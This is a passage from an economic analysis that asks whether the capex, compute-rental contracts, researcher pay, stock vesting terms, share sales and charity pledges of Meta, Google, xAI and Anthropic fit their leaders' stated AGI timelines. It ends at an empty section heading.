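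The weak point is the cost of being late. If progress is gradual, as Zuckerberg expects, a company that has built too little should get some warning and could rent capacity while it waited for its own data centers. Anthropic's shortage in 2026 cost it a few billion dollars, far less than the figures in the table. That shortage came during ordinary growth in demand, though, and chips might be impossible to rent at any price if superintelligence were close and every lab wanted them.

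### Advertising, layoffs and plans for 2027

Advertising can explain much of Meta's spending, even without superintelligence. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, 26% more than a year earlier, and said AI was already adding substantial advertising revenue through better recommendations and more efficient sales. The increase was $13.4 billion for the quarter, or about $53 billion a year. Meta doesn't say how much of it came from AI. If AI accounted for half, the extra $27 billion a year would repay 2025's capex of $72 billion in less than three years, not counting running costs.

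If advertising justifies another $72 billion of spending in 2026, about half of the roughly $140 billion Meta plans to spend that year needs a different explanation. Meta says its investments in the superintelligence lab will take longer to pay off than those in its core business. Three years of this unexplained spending would total about $200 billion, close to the amount Zuckerberg said he could bear to misspend. The comparison depends on a guess about how much spending advertising justifies, but it suggests that Meta's capex budget might fund both an ordinary business and a long-shot bet.

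In May 2026 Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI-focused teams, partly to help fund its infrastructure. The savings are small next to the capex. If each of the roughly 8,000 lost jobs had cost $400,000 a year, Meta would save $3.2 billion a year, less than the assumed pay of the 50 star researchers. The efficiency gains expected from agents are therefore a more convincing motive. Zuckerberg linked the reorganization to his executives' optimism about tools such as Claude Code, so it was a bet that AI would improve within months. He admitted in July that the bet had not yet succeeded. The layoffs are the best evidence in Meta's actions of a short timeline, but only for AI that helps with office work and programming.

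Rival labs have also hired key employees away from Meta, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, and a recruiter told The Philadelphia Inquirer that public contests for stars could leave existing staff feeling undervalued. A star who leaves after a year costs Meta less, because most of the stock has not yet vested, but takes along whatever the lab has learned. Departures therefore make the pay harder to justify and lower the lab's chance of success in the asymmetric-loss calculation, but they give no evidence about q.

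Zuckerberg's disappointment with agents in July did not reduce Meta's spending. In April Meta had raised its 2026 capex forecast from $115–135 billion to a maximum of $145 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Development 'Hasn't Accelerated' Despite Billions Invested* (2026). After the July remark, Meta (2026) narrowed the range to $130–145 billion in its second-quarter results, and in October it raised the minimum again, to $135 billion. The maximum didn't change, so Meta mostly became more certain of its existing plan. It had probably ordered much of this capacity long before July, so slow progress on agents in the spring was unlikely to change its 2026 spending.

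Meta's plans for 2027 are more revealing, because it can still change them. It says it expects to continue "investing aggressively", after a quarter in which its capex of $34.9 billion exceeded the cash from its operations by $2.1 billion. Under the asymmetric-loss argument, if the threshold is 12% and the July news lowered Zuckerberg's estimate of the odds of early superintelligence from 40% to 30%, he should go on building. But a company might also continue because it expected its advertising to keep growing or was reluctant to admit a mistake.

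Meta's finances have become less comfortable since Zuckerberg made his argument. In September 2025 he contrasted the company with OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on investors for money. In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares to raise capital and pay employees, citing the scale of investment AI requires. It still held $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was in no financial danger. But selling those shares would shift more of the losses from a wrong bet to outside investors without reducing Zuckerberg's control.

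## Google and xAI: the longest and the shortest timelines

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it at the time, said AGI could still be five to ten years away. Musk, who led xAI, said he expected it in 2026. The companies' spending did not follow these dates. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to roughly double its capex, even though Hassabis's timeline left Google time to build more slowly. Musk's timeline gave xAI reason to keep every chip it could get in 2026, but in May it agreed to rent one of its two main data centers to Anthropic, a direct rival.

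### Dates from Hassabis, Legg and Musk

Hassabis has since brought his date forward by several years. Shane Legg, another co-founder and DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, has raised his odds.

| Speaker | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | before 2025 ended | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 |
| Musk | December 2025 | AGI in 2026 |
| Musk | December 2025 | AI smarter than all humans combined by 2030 |
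| Hassabis | December 2025 | AGI in five to ten years |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI around 2030, possibly sooner |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years |
| Legg | January 2026 | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 |
| Legg | late November 2026 | 65% chance of AGI by 2028 |

Hassabis's dates come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and his most recent estimate means 2028 or 2029. It isn't clear how quickly he changed his mind, because other outlets give different figures for his earlier estimates, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In a 2026 talk that the newsletter The AI Corner summarized, he put the odds of AGI by 2030 at 50% and said it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He has also acknowledged using some of his more urgent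 language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Very few skilled professionals would pass. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that Legg's minimal AGI only has to handle standard human cognitive tasks. Legg can therefore think AGI is likely by 2028, and Hassabis can say 2028 or 2029, without disagreeing about the technology. Inc. Russia, which reported Legg's 65% estimate, said he raised it after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, many of which nobody had independently checked.

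Musk's record is worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his forecast for the end of 2025 as missed. His next date was 2026, which he gave in an interview quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. Since Hassabis still thought in October that AGI was two to three years away, Musk will probably miss that date too, unless his definition of AGI is much less demanding. His forecast for 2030 is still open.

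A missed date doesn't prove that Musk was insincere, or even very wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. The Ledger also marks as missed Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, but Claude was writing that share of Anthropic's code by September 2026. If Musk's one year took three times as long, AGI would arrive by the end of 2028, close to Hassabis's date. But Todd's finding comes from forecasts of much smaller steps, so it's only a loose guide here.

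### What Alphabet's capex pays for

Alphabet expected to spend $91 billion to $93 billion on capex in 2025, according to the trading platform Moomoo's (2025) summary of its earnings call. It plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. In the third quarter alone it spent a record $51.4 billion, $9.1 billion more than the cash its operations brought in, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). The previous quarter was the first in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company in which it burned cash, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

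Only part of this money is a bet on AGI. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Half of that goes to Google Cloud, where some of it runs Gemini, Google's AI model, for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with older systems such as recommendations. If business customers' use of Gemini takes 15% of the total and the older systems take 20%, DeepMind's models account for 45% (30% inside Google and 15% in Cloud), which fits Epoch's guess of slightly under half. Google had about three times as much compute as OpenAI, but Epoch couldn't tell whether DeepMind itself had more than OpenAI.

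Cloud has enough orders to justify its half of the spending. Its revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by about $15.6 billion from a year earlier, compared with about $8 billion for advertising. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) attributed the first version of the 2026 spending plan, $175 billion to $185 billion, to customer demand and growing opportunities.

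Alphabet's results for "Alphabet-level activities" give a better idea of how much it spends on research into general-purpose AI. Alphabet reported a $7.66 billion loss on that line in the third quarter, equal to 6% of its revenue, mainly because of AI research and development. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute in the same quarter. If two-thirds of that went to research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, that comes to $6.7 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Alphabet's includes staff and other costs. But they suggest that Google spends about as much on AI research as Anthropic does, even though Alphabet's capex was five times Anthropic's compute spending.

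Alphabet has also committed to $924.4 billion of purchases, covering chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Customers have signed for $567.7 billion of future purchases, $357 billion less than Alphabet's own purchase commitments. At the third quarter's rate, Alphabet's operations would generate $357 billion in cash in a little over two years, so it doesn't need AGI to pay these bills. Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centers and power equipment, so it would lose money if AI demand collapsed and those companies couldn't pay.

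### Colossus and SpaceX's accounts

xAI merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, in February 2026. SpaceX filed for a stock-market listing in May, which made xAI's finances public for the first time. Its AI segment, which also includes the social network X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 the segment took $7.72 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion of capex, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026). That is about $31 billion a year. The venture capitalist Tunguz puts the AI segment at 17% of SpaceX's revenue, which implies total revenue of about $19 billion in 2025. SpaceX was therefore spending more on AI infrastructure than its whole business earned in sales.

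Most of the money went to two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that together they had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 in total, less than half as many as OpenAI. xAI aimed to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million.

Up to this point, xAI's spending was what one might expect from a company whose leader predicted AGI in 2026. Alphabet spent 40% of its revenue on capex in the third quarter of 2026, while SpaceX's AI capex alone was about 160% of its average quarterly revenue the year before. Then, in May, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, giving up a large part of its compute in the year Musk expected AGI.

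### The contracts with Anthropic

Anthropic initially agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Google's contract, worth at least $114.5 billion to July 2033, is similar in size but has very different terms. The table uses Tom's Hardware's account of Anthropic's filing.

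| | SpaceXAI | Google |
|---|---|---|

| Average per year | about $37 billion at full delivery | about $16 billion |

| Minimum payment | none after notice takes effect | Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the chips |
| Exit | either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Anthropic can leave only if Google breaches the contract |

Anthropic also gets access to Google's TPUs outside its contract with Google. With the Broadcom leases and the capacity due from 2028 to 2031, its TPU deals are worth $401 billion to $426 billion, just over half of the total that Tom's Hardware counted. Google won't receive all of this money, but a large part of a rival's research will run on chips it designed.

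If SpaceXAI charges the same price per chip throughout, $3.1 billion a month pays for at least 740,000 H100-equivalents, more than 40% of the combined capacity of Colossus 1 and the expanded Colossus 2. xAI could keep up to about 960,000 for itself, more than it had at the end of 2025. It is still building its own models. In a filing quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while giving outside customers access to "select compute capacity".

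### Why sell chips to a rival?

Suppose a company thinks that one lab will win most of the value of AGI, W billion dollars. It can rent out some of its chips for R billion dollars a year, or keep them and raise its chance of winning by d. It should keep them if d × W is greater than R, or

d > R/W.

The gain d includes the effect on the rival, because Anthropic is also less likely to win without those chips. The top prize in the table, $6.6 trillion, is roughly the market value that SpaceX has to reach for Musk to receive one of his share awards.

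| Value of winning | Gain in xAI's chances that makes keeping the chips worthwhile | Gain for Google |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 7.4 percentage points | 3.2 |
| $1 trillion | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| $6.6 trillion | 0.6 | 0.2 |

xAI is renting out perhaps two-fifths of its compute. If Musk believed that AGI was less than a year away, that the winner would take trillions and that compute would help decide the race, he could hardly have thought that keeping those chips would improve xAI's chances by less than 0.6 percentage points. So he probably doubted at least one of these things, or thought that xAI had almost no chance of winning either way. Google's sale is harder to interpret, because $16 billion a year is a small part of its compute budget.

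Selling also brings in money, so although xAI has fewer chips in 2026 and 2027, it may be able to afford more in 2028 and 2029. That is a good trade if the company expects AGI in 2029 but a bad one if it expects AGI in 2026.

Several explanations don't depend on anyone's AGI date, and the simplest is that xAI had spare capacity. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the deal as "monetizing dormant capacity" and argues that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company renting the servers that train it. The newsletter theinnovationattorney also concludes that Colossus was underused, noting that SpaceX disclosed no utilization rate for its one gigawatt of compute. xAI was short of customers, as the AI segment had 550 million monthly users but only 6.3 million paying subscribers. The contract alone doesn't prove that xAI had spare capacity,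 because Anthropic was short of chips and earned so much per dollar of serving compute that it could outbid xAI even for chips that xAI was using.

Google was short of computing capacity while it was selling chips to Anthropic, so spare capacity can't explain the sale. AFP's *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google agreed to rent compute from SpaceX, another rival, for about $30 billion through June 2029. Google called this "bridge capacity" for business customers whose demand had exceeded its expectations. Google must value Anthropic's long-term business enough to put up with the shortage, and the chips it promised Anthropic for 2030 don't help it serve customers in 2026 anyway.

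SpaceX also needed the money more. It had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March 2026, and its cash had fallen from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in three months. At that rate its cash would have run out before the end of September. Alphabet, with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, was under no such pressure. At full delivery, a year of Anthropic's rent would exceed SpaceX's entire debt, before running costs. With roughly $10 billion a year from Google, the total would be about $47 billion a year, well above SpaceX's AI capex at the first-quarter rate. The deals gave SpaceX large contracts to show investors just before it listed its shares, and The Decoder (2026) reports that it planned to sign more.

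Google's investment in Anthropic gives it a financial hedge. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, each 1% of the company is worth $15 billion, nearly a year's payments under the Google contract. Google therefore profits from Anthropic's growth as both a supplier and a shareholder. Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, so it profits if xAI does well, although that stake contributed to an $8.7 billion loss on equity investments in the third quarter. But these hedges are only financial. If Anthropic built AGI first, Google would become richer but would have little say over how Anthropic used it. Anthropic disclosed that "strategic business partners" hold most of its non-voting shares, and its founders' company will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

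Google may expect several companies to succeed. Refusing to sell to Anthropic would also do it limited damage, because it buys from Amazon, Microsoft and others, though the damage would be greater during a shortage. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over DeepMind from Hassabis in August, told the Financial Times that reaching AGI first was the lab's "fixed compass", according to *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the interview by Morris. Someone can want to be first without thinking second place is worthless. If Alphabet's board thought it was worthless, a seven-year supply contract with a leading rival would be very hard to defend.

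### Star researchers and Musk's shares

There are fewer reliable figures for researchers' pay at Google and xAI than at Meta or OpenAI, but Google's difficulty in keeping its best people is well documented. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Days earlier, Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, had announced that he was going to OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind*. Jeff Dean, Alphabet's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals, another veteran researcher, also left that summer.

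By the pay test, Google had good reason to compete for the researchers who left. If everything it bought in 2025 and 2026 lasts five years, a year's use costs about $58 billion, and slightly under half of that, say $27 billion, goes to DeepMind's models. Someone who made this compute 1% more productive would be worth about $270 million a year, several times the annual value of Meta's best-documented offers. We don't know what Google offered, so we can't tell whether it refused to pay that much or the researchers left for other reasons. Jumper hasn't said why he left. Kavukcuoglu says that Google still attracts impressive outside hires and that developing its own star researchers is one of its greatest strengths.

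Hassabis's own change of role is also hard to interpret. He gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August, after model delays and a string of departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He said that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted to focus on its broader development (ANI, 2026, *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role*). He also plans to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Someone who expects AGI in two or three years might well think that preparing society for it matters more than managing the next model, but the delays alone could explain the change.

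*SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) describes an award to Musk of about 302 million shares, worth about $154 billion. He receives it only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $6.6 trillion and builds data centers in orbit that deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year, more than 300 times what Amodei expected the whole industry to build in 2029. The award gives Musk a reason to pursue enormous amounts of compute, but it isn't evidence that he expects AGI in 2026 or any other particular year.

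### Did spending change when the dates did?

Hassabis shortened his timeline within a year, which allows a rough test of whether Alphabet's spending follows it. Most of Alphabet's capex increase for 2026 came while his timeline was longest. When he was still saying five to ten years, Alphabet set its first 2026 capex plan, with a midpoint of $180 billion, almost double the 2025 figure. By July, after he had moved to around 2030, Alphabet had raised the midpoint by 11%, to $200 billion. In October he moved to 2028 or 2029, and Alphabet left the plan unchanged, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

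This test is limited because Alphabet couldn't have bought many more chips at short notice in October, and Hassabis doesn't set its budget. Alphabet expects capex to rise significantly again in 2027, and its leaders may privately have expected AGI sooner than Hassabis said in public. But growth in cloud orders explains the timing better than his AGI dates do.

Within months, xAI went from spending far beyond its revenue to renting out a large share of its compute. Musk's forecast of AGI in 2026 didn't change much, and its deadline was still more than half a year away. Debt and a shortage of paying customers explain the shift better than any new view of the technology.

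The contracts' exit terms fit the stated timelines better than the amounts do. From early 2027, SpaceX can take its chips back from Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and it negotiated a similar right in its deal with Google. A company that expected a breakthrough soon would want that option. Google, whose leaders had longer timelines when it signed, promised capacity until 2033 and would presumably have to breach the contract to take it back sooner. Even this evidence is weak, because Anthropic can also leave on 90 days' notice. A supplier with $29 billion of debt would normally prefer a customer that couldn't leave, so SpaceX may have accepted the clause because it valued the right to recall its chips, or because Anthropic insisted on it.

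## Four-year stock grants and employees' share sales

Employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit any shares that have not yet vested. AI companies can therefore take back much of what they promise researchers, as SpaceX can reclaim its chips from Anthropic on 90 days' notice. A four-year grant made in late 2026 runs until late 2030, well past the dates when Amodei and OpenAI expect AI to do much of the research, but the company owes the full grant only if it still employs the researcher at the end.

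### What a four-year grant commits a company to

Most of Anthropic's restricted stock requires four years of service and a stock-market listing, which took place in November 2026. If a grant made that month vests in equal quarterly installments, 31% of it will have vested by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. By early 2029, when Amodei thinks there is a 50% chance that the country of geniuses will exist, 56% will have vested. A company that made this grant and shared OpenAI's timeline would therefore be offering more than two-thirds of the stock for work done after it expected the automated researcher to arrive.

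In June 2026 Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of expense to record on its restricted stock, over an average of about 2.1 years. This doesn't necessarily mean its grants are shorter than four years. The average share in a new four-year grant with quarterly vesting vests after 2.1 years, so the figure is what one would expect from ordinary grants made recently. NDTV Profit reports another $3.1 billion of expense on other awards, over about 1.3 years.

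A company that believes its AGI timeline would not necessarily offer shorter terms and more money up front, because it can stop paying a researcher who loses the job. Suppose a grant is worth $1 million a year for four years, and the researcher either keeps the job throughout or loses it to AI after two years. The company and the researcher may disagree about how likely the job loss is.

| Chance that the job ends, according to the company | According to the researcher | What the company expects to pay | What the grant is worth to the researcher |
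|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 50% | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the second row, the company gains from a long grant because the researcher values the last two years at more than the company expects to pay for them. In the third row, the company would do better to offer $3 million over two years, which the researcher values just as much and which costs $0.8 million less. Short terms therefore make most sense when recruits are more convinced of a short timeline than their employer is. A company that privately expected to automate research by 2028 would have good reason to keep four-year vesting, provided its recruits didn't expect the same.

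Companies usually fix the number of shares when they make a grant, so if an automated researcher multiplied the share price by five, the shares due in 2029 and 2030 would cost existing shareholders five times as much. A company that expected this would rather pay in cash. Anthropic pays its staff roughly $11 billion a year in stock and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could have replaced some of that stock with cash. But cash also protects the company from the bankruptcy that Amodei worries about, and unvested shares give researchers a reason to stay through the years when losing them to a rival would hurt most.

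### Terms at the other companies

| Company | Reported terms | Stated timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | four years for most restricted stock, plus a listing condition now met | even odds of powerful AI by early 2029 |
| OpenAI | no waiting period before new employees' shares start to vest | automated researcher by March 2028 |
| Meta | four years in the best-documented offers, with up to 40% of Matt Deitke's paid in the first year | none |
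| SpaceX (Musk only) | shares tied to a $6.6 trillion market value and data centers in orbit | AGI in 2026 |

OpenAI's change affects only the start of the grant. Someone who leaves after six months would keep an eighth of a four-year grant, rather than getting nothing as they would under a one-year wait. This helps recruits who expect to change jobs soon, perhaps because rivals keep making offers, but the final installment doesn't arrive any sooner. If OpenAI had wanted to match its pay to March 2028, it could have shortened the grant.

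Meta has no target date for AGI, yet it made the offer most heavily weighted toward the first year. It also reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch a package lasting at least six years, though Meta disputed the report. Its executives' options depend on the company reaching a set market value by 2031. The terms vary with how badly a company wanted someone and how it hoped to keep them, and they aren't shorter at companies whose leaders have shorter timelines.

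If custom explains four-year vesting, a company should offer researchers and salespeople the same schedule. A company that expected AI to automate research would treat the two groups differently, because automation would threaten research jobs first. If it cut new researchers' grants to two years in 2027 but kept sales staff on four, it would be acting as though it expected research work to change sooner. If it shortened grants because of competition, the shorter terms should go mainly to people with offers from rivals, not to every new researcher.

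### What Anthropic's staff and founders have sold

Anthropic's employees could sell some of their shares before the company listed. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. TechBriefly's *anthropic initiates 6 billion share sale at 350 billion valuation* (2026) describes a larger sale in February 2026, worth $5 billion to $6 billion depending on how many employees took part.

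The listing in November valued Anthropic at about 24 times the 2025 figure, although new shares issued in the meantime make the gain per share smaller. People who sold in 2025 missed a large gain, but they could hardly have known that. Anthropic spent several hundred million dollars on its own shares in a year when it spent far more on compute than it took in as revenue. It might have done so because it thought $61.5 billion was much too low, but it could equally have wanted to help staff buy houses so that they didn't leave.

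At the listing, existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or $1.96 billion in total. NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the sellers were the seven founders. Anthropic had been considering such sales since at least August, along with longer lock-ups than usual (agreements not to sell for a fixed period after a listing), according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

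The founders' stakes were worth about $140 billion at the listing price, so they sold 1.4% of what they owned, or an average of $280 million each. A sale that small is almost no evidence of doubt, since anyone whose whole fortune was in one company would want some money elsewhere. Their lock-up lasts up to 365 days, so they can sell the rest by November 2027, more than a year before the midpoint of Amodei's forecast. Founders, directors and top executives must report their trades publicly, so outsiders will see whether they do.

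Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that other employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first trading day and will be able to sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, early in 2027. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that the 5,300 employees together hold $232 billion in shares, so they could sell up to $23 billion in the first window. The estimate probably leaves out the founders, because Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that up to 316 million shares held by people other than the founders could trade that day, and at the listing price those shares were worth a little more than a tenth of $232 billion. If so, the average employee would hold about $44 million, though early employees presumably own far more than recent ones.

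### Selling, holding and what each implies

An employee can be very optimistic about Anthropic and still want to sell shares. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for investors, an investor holds the amount that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. For example, an employee might own nothing but company shares, which will either triple in value or lose 80% of it.

| Chance that the shares triple | Average gain on the shares | Share of holdings to sell |
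|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 63% |
| 60% | 88% | 45% |
| 80% | 144% | 10% |

Someone who sold 45%, the most the first two windows allow, could therefore still expect the remaining shares to nearly double. Many investors consider the Kelly rule too risky and would sell more than it recommends. Taxes are another reason to sell, because US law treats restricted stock as income when the employee receives the shares, and an employee on the top rates in California owes about half their value in tax.

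The chance that a lab's share price rises also differs from the chance of AGI, because a rival could build AGI first or the market might have priced it in already. An employee who expects AGI soon may even be more eager to sell. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi notes that the two perform identically if AI kills everyone. By the same logic, someone who thinks that outcome is likely has less reason to save, and might prefer to spend the money or give it away while it can still do some good.

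Employees' decisions to hold their shares are just as hard to interpret while lock-ups last. OpenAI's staff can't sell on a stock exchange because Altman has postponed the company's listing, probably until 2027. At Anthropic, once the first two windows close, most employees must use preset plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the regulatory minimum, Mint reports. Employees therefore won't be able to sell on the day they see a worrying headline, or hold on because a new model has just impressed them. Securities law also forbids them to trade on important information that the public lacks, so legal sales can't reveal a secret breakthrough.

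Comparing groups of employees would help separate sales driven by doubt from sales made to diversify. Equally rich researchers and salespeople have the same reasons to diversify and pay the same taxes, but researchers have a better idea of how fast the technology is moving. If researchers sold much more of their permitted amount than salespeople did, that would suggest doubt about the technology. What sellers buy is also evidence, since someone who moves the money into chipmakers and rival AI companies still expects AI to do well, while someone who buys government bonds may not. Anthropic could see some of this in its own records, but outsiders mostly can't.

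### Pledges to charity

Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledges have no legal force. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the prospectus, which describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of the founders' intentions. The founders have not decided on recipients, amounts or timing. Someone who expected AI to transform society by 2030 might well make such a pledge, but so might any billionaire interested in charity, and the founders can wait to see what happens before giving.

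Employees' pledges are slightly better evidence of what they expect, because about half the staff take part in a program with concrete terms. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gives three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer staff pledge. She cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must come from longer-serving staff. Employees have pledged about a tenth of the shares they own.

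With matching that generous, anyone who hoped to give money away someday would do it through the company, whatever they thought about AGI. Pledging also brings influence. Anthropic issues employees other than the founders a special class of shares that vote only on certain matters, and thezvi reports that the votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares pledged. These votes could matter in a dispute over safety, since the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

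How quickly employees give their money away would be more revealing. Many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and many will probably use donor-advised funds, which let donors give now and choose charities later, with no minimum yearly payout. Donors who expected powerful AI by early 2029 and wanted to influence how it went would have less than two years to spend the money. If most of it were still in the funds in 2029, either the donors had longer timelines or they had been slow to find good uses for it. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that deploying charitable money is hard and "not an automatic step".

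Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake worth about $74 billion in late November. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. If the company grew tenfold, this would add 10 percentage points if each 50% is measured from the previous step, or 36 if each is measured from the original baseline. These terms suit a company that thinks it may become enormous, and shareholders give up nothing extra if it doesn't. Anthropic gives disruption to workers as an example of a problem the fund might address, which fits Amodei's forecasts. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it has no timetable for paying anything out.

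### Leaving before the shares vest

Giving up unvested shares costs a researcher money, so it is a stronger signal than publishing a forecast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). NDTV reported that he left two months before Anthropic's listing and before his equity vested.

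Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere about the danger, but it isn't clear what it implies about when he expected AGI. If he thought a catastrophe was likely within a few years, shares vesting in 2029 were worth less to him than to a colleague who expected a normal career, so he was giving up less. He might also have left over safety practices while expecting AGI in the 2040s. Coxon is only one person, and the thousands who stayed may disagree with him, want to influence the company from inside, or not want to lose the money.

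Departures to rival labs are even weaker evidence about timelines, because the new employer often replaces the shares a recruit forfeits. When it replaces them in full, outsiders can conclude only that the rival offered more or had better prospects.

### Why researchers could become more valuable

So far the date test has assumed that AI replaces researchers on the date a leader gives. But AI might do part of their work first, which can raise their value. If AI does half of the tasks in a research project at negligible cost, researchers can spend all their time on the other half and finish twice as many projects. If AI does 90% of the tasks, they can finish ten times as many.

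How much a company would pay for another researcher then depends on the value of the extra projects. The table compares three cases, with the value without AI set to 1. In the last column, every doubling of research output is worth the same amount, which resembles Amodei's claim that returns to research compute are logarithmic.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Value grows in proportion to output | Value grows with the square root of output | Every doubling is worth the same |
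|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher doesn't lose value in any of the three cases until AI does the last task. After that, the company can get more research by running more copies of the AI, and the researcher adds nothing. An employer who expected this would pay more each year until research was fully automated and then stop paying, so a four-year grant that lapses on dismissal would suit it well. But the model leaves out computing power. If experiments are waiting for chips, researchers who finish their other tasks sooner will just have to wait, and their value will rise less or not at all.

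AI already does part of the work. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their previous rate. NPR reports that researchers attribute most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI tools in its own research. If the tools alone made progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast, then under the simple model AI would be doing between a third and a half of the tasks. METR found no clear bottleneck in data or computing power, which makes the chip queue a smaller worry, at least for Anthropic.

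Long-term stock grants are easier to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline than with Anthropic's. OpenAI expects people to supervise its automated researcher, so they would still have some work after March 2028. That is consistent with its stock costs, which it reportedly expects to keep rising through 2030. Amodei's powerful AI would do far more of the work, and it is hard to see what research tasks would be left for most of Anthropic's staff, except setting the company's goals and checking that the AI is safe. Shares that vest in 2030 fit his forecast mainly because Anthropic doesn't have to deliver them to people it has dismissed.

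### Headcount

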